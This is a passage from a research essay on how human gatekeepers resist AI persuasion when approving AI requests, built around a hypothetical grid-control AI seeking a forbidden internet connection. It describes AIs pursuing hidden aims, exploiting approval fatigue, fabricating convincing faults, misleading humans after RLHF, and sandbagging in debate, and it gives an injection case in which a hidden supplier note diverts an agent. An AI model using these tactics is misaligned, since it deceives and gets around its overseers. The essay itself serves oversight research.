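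Opinions moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. The AI label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI, as 98 percent of those who saw no label said afterwards. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but on this evidence the rule will do little to reduce persuasion.

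People who saw the intent disclosure reported looking for flaws and thinking of counterarguments more. In the chat, 15.5 percent of them openly disagreed at least once, compared with 7.1 percent of those who saw no label. They sent slightly more messages and were not significantly angrier. This looks more like forewarning than reactance. But the researchers measured these reactions after the change in opinion, so they can't show that arguing back caused the smaller shift.

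About a fifth of the people who received the intent disclosure could not correctly recall it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced the shift by about 6.7 points among everyone who received it and by 8.6 points among those who took it in, which would leave the second group with a shift of only 4 or 5 points. A determined gatekeeper is unlikely to forget that the AI is trying to get something, so this lower figure may be more relevant.

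In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a more general warning in two experiments. They warned participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which side the model would take.

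Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent, give or take about 11 percentage points. The reductions were small in absolute terms, at 1.8 points in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second, because the chatbots moved unwarned people less than in the British study. Knowing which side the model would take added no detectable protection. This is mildly encouraging for gatekeepers, who may know that an AI will argue for a connection without knowing its purpose or what arguments it will use.

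These participants resembled gatekeepers in one way, because the model always argued against their existing view unless they started near the middle of the scale. The warning also did not significantly reduce their general trust in generative AI, so a company could probably warn its engineers about persuasion without making them ignore routine fault reports.

Warnings don't always work this well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people chose a promoted book 61.2 percent of the time when a chatbot pushed it without warning, and 55.5 percent of the time with a warning and "Sponsored" labels. That difference could be due to chance. Random choice would have given 20 percent, so the warning and labels removed about a seventh of the chatbot's effect, and less than a third even at the edge of the margin of error. The shoppers may have seen no reason to resist, because the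 researchers chose the promoted books at random, so these were no worse than the others, and few shoppers would have had a prior view to defend. If so, a warning helps mainly when people want to keep the view they already have, as a determined gatekeeper does.

### How much of the effect remains

Halving the average shift could reduce the number of false grants by more than half. The invented gatekeepers described earlier have an average willingness of 10 and consent at 50. Without persuasion, 0.4 percent would consent. A 13-point shift raises that to 3.6 percent, but a 6.3-point shift raises it to only about 1.2 percent. In a company with 20 such engineers, the chance that at least one would consent falls from 52 percent to about 22 percent, again assuming that persuasion shifts everyone equally and that each engineer decides independently.

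Determined gatekeepers already know that the AI may try to persuade them, so their resistance already includes the benefit of a warning. A company therefore can't take an AI's effect on its engineers and halve it because it plans to warn them. The experiments are more useful for choosing a starting estimate, and for a gatekeeper the 6.3-point shift in people who were warned is a better guide than the 13-point shift in people who weren't.

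The remaining 6.3 points were measured in people who had made no resolution and lost nothing by changing their minds. No known experiment has measured how much persuasion remains in people who have resolved to refuse. Resolve might remove nearly all of it. It might also add little to the warning, if both work mainly by making people look for objections. Or the gatekeeper's opinion might move just as far, but the gatekeeper might refuse anyway. Some people in the AI-box games gave in despite having both a warning and a resolution, but the games can't show how often this would happen.

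Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that a disclosure could also wear off as people get used to seeing it, and an engineer may see the same banner on every shift for a year. They also point out that a disclosure can mislead, because it depends on what the organization using the chatbot reports. In their experiment, the researchers could quote the chatbot's instructions, but if an AI developed an aim that nobody had given it, the company would have no instructions to quote.

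### Deciding not to let arguments count

Besides looking for flaws in an argument, a gatekeeper can decide in advance that no argument will change the answer. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended a similar habit in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, later reposted on Slate Star Codex). When he was young, Alexander read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found the books obviously correct, then thought the same of the rebuttals and of the replies to the rebuttals. Other fringe writers were almost as convincing, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the convincing arguments had to be wrong.

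Alexander concluded that trying to judge such arguments was pointless for someone without the relevant expertise. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true. Alexander is willing to tell someone that their case makes complete sense and still refuse to change position at all.

The same reasoning applies to the engineer. Suppose 5 percent of the AI's requests for a connection are justified, and justified and unjustified requests are equally likely to come with a convincing message. After reading a convincing message, the engineer should still think the request has a 5 percent chance of being justified. If justified requests were twice as likely as unjustified ones to come with a convincing message, the chance would rise only to about 10 percent.

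A convincing message could even count against the request, because an AI inventing a fault can make all the details fit, while evidence of a real fault is often untidy. If 60 percent of justified requests and 90 percent of unjustified ones came with a convincing message, reading one should lower the engineer's estimate that the request is justified from 5 percent to about 3 percent. A gatekeeper who notices a sudden urge to approve something forbidden might reasonably treat that urge as a warning sign.

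The stakes strengthen the case for refusal. If a false grant would do 99 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal, the engineer should approve only when at least 99 percent sure. An engineer who starts at 5 percent would need evidence nearly 1,900 times as likely to appear when a request is justified as when it isn't. A message from an AI that can write equally well about real and imaginary faults can't provide evidence nearly that strong. Refusing every such message can therefore be rational, even though it means refusing some good requests.

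This does not require the engineer to be stupid or badly informed. Alexander trusts ordinary reasoning on most subjects and abandons it mainly in unfamiliar fields known for deceptive arguments. The engineer may be an expert on power grids and still be unable to check the AI's claims tonight. Against a persuader much more capable than any human, even an expert could be in the position of a novice reading Velikovsky.

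Alexander also suspects that very clever people may be slow to learn this habit because they have never been hurt by believing an argument they lacked the skill to judge. This is speculation, but a company that hires its gatekeepers for their intelligence should take it seriously. In the half-remembered series of AI-box games mentioned earlier, the only gatekeeper who held out refused to discuss the question beyond a certain point.

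The policy has to cover arguments about the policy itself, or the AI could argue that tonight's request falls outside it. The company can make this harder by defining the forbidden action in physical terms, such as plugging in a particular cable, so that engineers don't have to judge whether a request is an exception. It can also tell engineers that they are allowed to lose the argument, admit it and still refuse. They then have to control only what they do, which is easier than controlling what they believe.

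### Whether resolve lasts

A policy of refusing everything works only while the gatekeeper wants to follow it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 15 percent of AI's effect on opinions remained after several months. If each conversation moved a warned gatekeeper 6.3 points and the same share remained, the lasting change would be about 0.9 points per conversation. If those changes added up, moving a gatekeeper from 10 to 50 would take 43 conversations, or about two months at one per work shift. Nobody has shown that they add up. People may also stop responding to an argument they have heard before, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely moved the participants in Kalla's field experiment.

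A gatekeeper's resolve could also weaken if they come to care about the AI. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine is the best-known example of someone who took an AI's side. The Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reports that Lemoine began talking to the chatbot LaMDA in the autumn of 2021 to test whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. The conversations turned to religion, rights and personhood. Lemoine thought that Isaac Asimov's fictional law requiring robots to protect their own existence treated them as slaves. LaMDA asked whether a butler was a slave. When Lemoine answered that butlers get paid, LaMDA replied that it didn't need money because it was an AI. Lemoine said this exchange "led me down the rabbit hole."

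By April 2022 Lemoine was sharing a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" with Google executives. Executives looked into the claim and rejected it. Google then put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, and Lemoine decided to go public. Lodewick (2022), in *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, reports Lemoine's statement that LaMDA asked for an attorney and that Lemoine invited one home to talk to it. If that account is right, an employee assigned to test an AI did what it asked at considerable risk to their career.

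However, Lemoine was not a determined gatekeeper. Google had asked Lemoine to look for offensive language, not to refuse requests, and nothing suggests that Lemoine had resolved to resist LaMDA. Tiku also thought Lemoine might have been predisposed to believe in LaMDA. Lemoine was an ordained mystic Christian priest, and concluded as a priest that LaMDA was a person before trying to prove it by experiment.

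It is also unclear how much LaMDA was leading the conversation. When Tiku asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said LaMDA had told Tiku what Tiku wanted to hear. It could have done the same with Lemoine, in which case an AI with no plan to persuade anyone may have helped him talk himself into defending it.

Many more people defended GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI removed it in August 2025. Users protested, and OpenAI restored it within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model for good, only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day. OpenAI retired it in February, even though the protests were then at their largest.

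Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 27 percent showed signs of emotional attachment, and about 13 percent described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts over eight months. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 29 percent appealed to users' rights. People can therefore oppose a company's decision about an AI for reasons besides affection for it.

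*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. The protests fit that warning, but the posts can't show whether GPT-4o encouraged anyone to protest. The posts also come from people who chose to speak up, and Lai's sample contains only 381 accounts. A company can't use either study to estimate how many of its engineers would become attached to an AI after a year.

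Experiments that assign people to an AI avoid this problem. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. The warm versions were initially 11 points more engaging, but this lead shrank to 4 points over 20 conversations.

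Attachment followed a different pattern. People who had a warm version felt sadder about the end of their conversations, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. This sadness rose over the month in every group, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Their sense that the AI understood them fell over the same period. An engineer could therefore enjoy an AI less and less and still become more reluctant to lose it.

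People who discussed personal and emotional topics also relied on the AI more than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from about 7 points to 10 over the month. A company could reduce this risk by giving its engineers an AI that speaks formally and discouraging personal conversations with it. These precautions might matter early, since *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research suggesting that a relationship with an AI can form after about a week of regular use.

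None of these participants had a duty to refuse anything, and being sad to lose an AI is very different from giving it a forbidden connection. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults in four waves, is more relevant to repeated pressure. Researchers could use it to study whether people become easier or harder to persuade with practice, but its participants were chosen to represent the Italian population, not for their determination to refuse.

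A company can choose gatekeepers less sympathetic to AI than Lemoine was, but it can't tell from a job interview how they will feel after a year of working with an AI. It might do better to give the decision to someone who hasn't spent that year with it. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program, not a person. Distance from LaMDA may have helped, but Mitchell had also warned about this illusion in an earlier paper, so we can't separate the benefit of distance from that of being prepared.

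## Telling a good request from a well-argued bad one

Companies require sign-off because some requests should be approved. If the power company wanted every connection request refused, it could remove the cable instead of having an engineer guard it. To approve the right requests, a gatekeeper has to respond to reasons, and an AI can give bad reasons that seem convincing.

The AI-box games leave out this dilemma because a gatekeeper wins by refusing and loses nothing by turning down an AI that deserved release. Someone who typed "no" for two hours would win every game but would be useless at the power company, where some requests should be granted.

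### What persuasion costs a firm gatekeeper

*Signal detection theory* is a way of analysing decisions that people make on uncertain evidence. It separates *sensitivity*, which is how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, from the *criterion*, which is how much evidence they require before acting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that an overseer's accuracy can change because they have become better at telling the cases apart or because they have become more suspicious, and a single accuracy score can't show which.

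Suppose the engineer scores each request for apparent merit and approves every one that scores above a threshold. Good requests score 2 on average and bad ones 0, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This is the theory's basic model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people working with automated aids.

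| Situation | Threshold | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Persuasion adds 1 to bad requests | 1 | 84% | 50% |
| Persuasion adds 1 to bad requests, and the engineer becomes stricter | 2 | 50% | 16% |
| Persuasion adds 1 to all requests, and the engineer becomes stricter | 2 | 84% | 16% |

In the third row, the engineer has brought false grants back to their original level but now refuses half of the good requests. Persuasion therefore harms the company even when the gatekeeper resists it.

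Eloquence does harm by making good and bad requests look more alike. The last row shows that it does no harm if it helps both equally and the engineer allows for it. Bad requests probably gain more from skilful presentation, because a real fault already looks real when described plainly.

The loss is much larger when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. Suppose nine requests in ten are good, but a false grant does 99 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. The engineer should then approve only scores that are at least 11 times as likely to come from a good request as from a bad one (99 divided by the 9-to-1 odds). Without persuasion, that means a threshold of about 2.2, which lets through 42 percent of good requests and 1.4 percent of bad ones. Once persuasion has halved the gap, the best threshold is about 3.9, and only 3 percent of good requests get through. Even an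 engineer who allows for persuasion perfectly may therefore be almost as unhelpful as one who refuses everything. If persuasion closed the gap completely, refusing everything would be the best policy.

A very accurate AI, however, gives the engineer a reason to accept more of its requests. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a signal-detection model to show that people advised by an AI more accurate than they are do better by leaning towards acceptance. This is sound advice if the AI's errors are honest, but it also means that an AI with a hidden aim faces a gatekeeper who has good reason to set a low threshold.

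### Wrong answers that look right

The example assumes that presentation can make bad requests look better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on human approval described earlier, can make wrong answers look better too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models either to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, rewarding output that a stand-in for human judges would approve. They then paid people to judge answers from before and after the training, paying more for correct judgements.

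People approved the trained models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was barely more correct. The share of people who accepted a wrong answer rose from 41 to 65 percent in one question-answering test, from 47 to 70 percent in another, and from 30 to 48 percent in programming. If the judges' thresholds for approval stayed the same, the training made wrong answers about the passages seem better by about 0.6 standard deviations, and wrong programs by about 0.5.

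Judges who checked programs put slightly more effort into the trained model's work, spending a little longer on it and writing slightly more tests. But its wrong programs could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, whereas wrong programs from before the training usually failed the first. The training helps explain this, because judges tended to write simple tests and the researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. In the question-answering tests, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

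The judges' task was harder because they had only three minutes to decide about a passage that would take about a quarter of an hour to read. An engineer with a whole night might do better, though not if the AI says the city will lose power within hours. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained directly on correctness misled people much less often when they were wrong. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem, and that greater skill at a task need not make a model's mistakes harder to spot.

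Explanations can make people more willing to accept an answer without helping them judge it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw the relevant facts and a prediction from GPT-4o. Some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

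The explanations did not significantly change how often people were right. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but the extremely persuasive version added little, perhaps because its exaggerated language put them off. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as their reliance on right ones. The explanations lowered people's threshold for accepting a prediction without making them better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. GPT-4o was arguing for predictions it had actually made, so the experiment doesn't show what explanations from a deliberately deceptive model would do.

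*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that unchanged accuracy can hide this kind of shift. It found that "hypothesis-driven" AI, which helps people weigh possible answers instead of recommending one, left their threshold about where it was without AI.

What an explanation contains also matters. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines *false trust* as the share of answers people accept that are wrong. This share was very high when people saw only arguments for an answer, and lowest when they saw arguments on both sides. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people reported using the AI's explanations only slightly more often when it was right (55.5 percent of the time) than when it was wrong (48.1 percent). Some participants were able to find errors because they had evidence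 to compare the explanations with.

Questioning the AI may not help either. In the study of Boston Consulting Group employees mentioned earlier, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's advice on which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, GPT-4 first answered challenges with more statistics supporting its conclusion. If the consultants persisted, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, then mixed appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that much of that data was unrequested. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants in the study at 244, so it seems that fewer than a third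 tried to validate the advice.

Someone who has asked GPT-4 five hard questions may feel that they have checked its advice, even if it would have defended bad advice just as well.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, fairly criticizes the study for using a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a business problem that may have had no correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation was not clearly a mistake. The published accounts also describe GPT-4's tactics but not how many consultants gave in. The study is evidence that a model can respond to scrutiny with more persuasion, but it is weaker evidence that scrutiny makes people easier to persuade.

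### When a second AI argues the other side

If one AI can make a bad request look good, another might be able to expose it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judge chooses between them. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. A gatekeeper who hears only from the AI making the request is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

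In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, judges often did as well by answering without a debate.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate and consultancy on 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent after a debate and fell from 61 to 60 percent after a consultancy.

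The consultancies were quite similar to the engineer's problem. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75 percent of the time if the consultant was right and 51 percent if it was wrong. In signal-detection terms, good and bad advice were only about 0.65 standard deviations apart, compared with 2 in the engineer's case before any persuasion.

Debate mainly helped judges with mainstream views. When a consultant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 78 percent of the time if it was right and 61 percent if it was wrong. In debates, 43 percent of the mainstream judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it, while 13 percent of those who started with a right answer abandoned it. By this rough comparison, debate nearly doubled the gap between the rates of correct and mistaken changes, from about 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations. It also made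 judges less willing to change their minds in either direction, so they missed some corrections that a truthful consultant would have produced. Among sceptical judges, debate's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that used a stronger model and less familiar subjects. In its experiments with 507 people, Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while consultancy left it at about 50 percent. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time and 58 percent is still poor. After a debate, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or above out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but they made only 28 percent of the judgements.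 If the same figures held for an engineer who approved requests only when that confident, the engineer would still be wrong about one time in four.

Rhetoric can also sway the judges of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on early information, and told both sides not to invent facts. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. This may somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. But they didn't tailor the tricks to individual people, which might have made the effect larger.

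Only 30 percent of the judges correctly identified which side had used a trick, though those who did were less likely to choose that side. Speaking order mattered even more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. A company could easily arrange for the case against a connection to come first, but this would also put good requests at a disadvantage.

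Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity. Careful judges may be more likely to mention physical evidence, so the difference does not prove that telling an engineer to look for it would help.

Debate may also become less useful as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger relative to its overseer. A company would also need an opponent that tries to win. In the experiments, both debaters were copies of one model that argued for whichever side the researchers assigned. If the AI at the power company is secretly trying to get a connection, a second copy may share that goal and argue badly on purpose.

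*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which AIs work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. The judge then has less need to decide which AI argued better.

### Checks that do not rely on the AI's account

One way out of the dilemma is for the gatekeeper to rely on evidence they can check without trusting anything the AI says. In signal-detection terms, such evidence separates good requests from bad ones, and skilful presentation can't make a bad request look like a good one.

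In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person can safely accept a claim from an AI with unlimited computing power. A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the AI says. The person fixes the standard for acceptance in advance and rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. Clarifying answers can suggest where to look next, but they don't count towards acceptance.

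Suppose the AI says that every controller on the grid contains the same faulty code, and the engineer inspects randomly chosen controllers directly. Assume that if the claim is false, at least half of the controllers lack the fault. A false claim then has at most a 50 percent chance of passing a correct check. Because people make mistakes, Zhang and colleagues put the chance that a false claim passes at no more than 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), where *c* is the chance that the engineer does the check correctly and *q* is the chance that a false claim passes a correct check.

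An engineer who does 99 percent of checks correctly needs a claim to pass seven checks in a row to keep the risk of accepting a false one below 1 percent, and an engineer who does 90 percent correctly needs eight. But every check is also a chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If each of the engineer's mistakes causes a false alarm, the more careful engineer accepts a true claim 93 percent of the time and the less careful one only 43 percent. The trade-off between wrongly granting and wrongly refusing requests remains, but it now depends on how careful the engineer is rather than how eloquent the AI is.

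Random checks are much better at exposing a request that is fabricated throughout than one with a single hidden flaw. If the AI submits 200 changes to the control software and one is harmful, an engineer who inspects 20 at random has only a 10 percent chance of finding it. A 99 percent chance would require inspecting 198. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had a related problem. They ran real tests, but a wrong program could pass the few simple ones they chose.

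Checks are strongest when a machine can verify the whole claim. A proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof, will reject an invalid proof however persuasive the text around it is. The engineer must still make sure the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. Records the AI can't alter, physical measurements, and tests on a separate machine are also useful.

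A request usually combines several claims, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Claim in the AI's request | How the engineer could check it |
|---|---|
| The control software has a fault | Run the software on a separate machine with the input that should make it fail |
| The fault threatens the grid tonight | Compare the running version and settings with the company's own records, and read the instruments |
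| The repair depends on an online database | Ask the supplier, or look at the database from another computer |
| The AI will use the connection only for the repair | No check in advance can settle this |

The request could be bad even if the first three claims are all true. An AI that wants a connection for its own purposes has good reason to wait for a real fault, because the engineer's checks will then confirm those claims. The engineer may become more confident in the whole request after confirming everything except the most important claim.

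Zhang and colleagues' guarantees cover only claims that are definitely true or false and that someone can test. They don't extend to value judgements, such as whether a blackout would be worse than the risk of a connection. Predictions about what the AI will do usually turn out true or false only after the engineer has decided.

Urgency can also leave too little time for a check. If testing the software takes six hours and the AI says the blackout is three hours away, the engineer is back to judging how convincing the message sounds. The company can prepare by keeping a test system ready and deciding which checks a request must pass however little time remains.

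Sometimes the engineer doesn't need to know the AI's intentions. If the repair requires the database, someone can download it on another computer, inspect it and carry a copy to the closed network. This gives the AI the database it said it needed without giving it a connection.

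## How human sign-off works when AI systems ask for it

Independent checks help only if someone makes them before approving. The power company's engineer rarely gets a request for a connection and has already decided to refuse it. By contrast, most people who approve AI actions today are developers or ordinary users who want the AI to finish a job, and it may ask their permission dozens of times a day. Few have decided in advance to refuse anything, and the AI seldom needs to argue.

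### Approvals that took no persuasion

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often people approve actions that go beyond what they asked for. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions were unnecessary for its tasks, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The permission prompts described each action plainly and did not recommend approving it.

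One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI reviewer passed to them, which included all seven overreaching ones. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. In an exploratory analysis, the three groups approved 40, 46 and 67 percent of the overreaching actions they saw. People in the first group averaged about eight seconds per decision.

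Members of the third group had thought about permissions in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Comparing approval rates is somewhat unfair to them, because anyone who chose "never" didn't see the actions that rule covered and so wasn't counted in the rate. Even so, 60 percent of all overreaching actions went ahead in the third group, compared with 40 percent in the first. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

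Not all of these approvals were false grants. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many would probably have wanted that call however much they knew. The approval rates fall to 32, 40 and 61 percent if that call is excluded. The participants also had no real money or messages at risk.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve even more, accepting 97 percent of permission prompts according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic paid 1,053 people to do coding work and changed the text of one prompt in each session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

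An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Based on the published counts, requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have blocked 89.6 percent, so the testers would have blocked almost no additional commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why the automated check was becoming the default, so it was arguing for its own product. The testers weren't protecting their own files, and developers who are might do better. Some of the decline in refusals over a session could also occur because people who click through prompts quickly see more of them, and so make more of the later decisions. But the refusal rate was already very low at the start, at 17 percent, and nobody had tried to persuade these testers.

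The same agent's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people don't approve everything an AI proposes. Users may pay more attention to plans because they come up less often and cover the whole job.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

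The practitioners also described firm limits. In the survey, 56 percent said they would never give an agent full administrative control of a computer, and 62 percent said they would never give it sensitive data. These people resemble determined gatekeepers more than anyone else in the approval studies, but Salerno and colleagues did not test whether they would hold out. One interviewee asks an agent to justify a deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it personally. An AI could therefore persuade this person to delete files without gaining the power to delete them itself.

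An AI seeking a dangerous permission may therefore be more likely to get it by asking in the middle of a long run of routine prompts than by arguing for it. An engineer who is determined to refuse connections can still approve one without noticing. A company can reduce this risk by sending dangerous requests through a channel used for nothing else.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Even an attentive engineer can approve something harmful if no single request looks harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an AI to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the AI to copy the full invoice data into a report. The AI then asks to send the report to the auditor. It is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient,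 so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

In an experiment reported in November 2026, 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge six harmful and six harmless requests. Two-thirds of the harmful requests broke the user's rules only in combination with earlier steps.

| What reviewers saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
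| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized to show their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers with more information got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than only becoming more suspicious. In signal-detection terms, the gap between the two kinds of request grew from about 1.3 standard deviations with the short description to about 1.8 with the organized facts. Most of the improvement came from having more information. The benefit of organizing it is uncertain. The estimated reduction in harmful approvals was 7.9 points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4. Even with the best interface,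 people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

The earlier steps in these displays came from software that recorded the AI's actions without relying on the AI's own account, so a persuasive message could not change the record. Hossain and colleagues also tested the software without human reviewers. It detected 89 percent of violations, and when they let it block actions, the share of harmful actions that one agent completed fell from 43 to 5 percent.

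The power company faces the same problem. One engineer might let the AI save a diagnostic program on a maintenance laptop, and another might let a contractor take that laptop to an office with internet access. Neither engineer has connected the closed network to the internet, but a program the AI wrote has left that network. A ban on plugging in a particular cable is easy to follow and hard to argue with, but it doesn't cover this case. A person or some software has to track the combined effect of the approvals.

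### How overseeing AI can weaken the overseer

An engineer can recover from fatigue with a night's sleep, but a loss of skill lasts longer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued that "oversight degrades the overseer". Margaret Mitchell, the first author, disagreed with Blake Lemoine when he saw a computer program as a person.

Mitchell and colleagues build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links extended use of automation to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and lost skills. They also cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. If so, people asked to approve plans instead of single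 commands would pay more attention, but they might then stop checking whether the AI follows the plan.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, so an inattentive overseer's approvals could help shape the next model.

This position paper does not include a study of overseers over time. Some of the research it cites concerns people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and they may lose different skills from people who check an AI's work. The paper gives good reason to expect overseers' skills to decline, but a company can't use it to estimate how fast its engineers would lose theirs.

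The decline matters for persuasion because, as the studies of nurses suggested, people resist best when they understand the request. If an AI finds every fault in the grid's software for a year, the engineer may remain as determined as ever but end up knowing little more about that software than the nurses who complied knew about the drug.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognize fatigue, preserving their skills in the work itself, and adding deliberate friction at important moments. But when the danger is persuasion, rotation gives the AI more chances to find a gatekeeper who will give in. A company could instead let only a few engineers approve connections and rotate their other duties, so that each regularly looks for faults without the AI's help.

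### Two maintainers who refused

In two known cases, an AI agent pressured a person who had the power to refuse it. Both people maintained open-source software and decided which changes from outsiders to accept.

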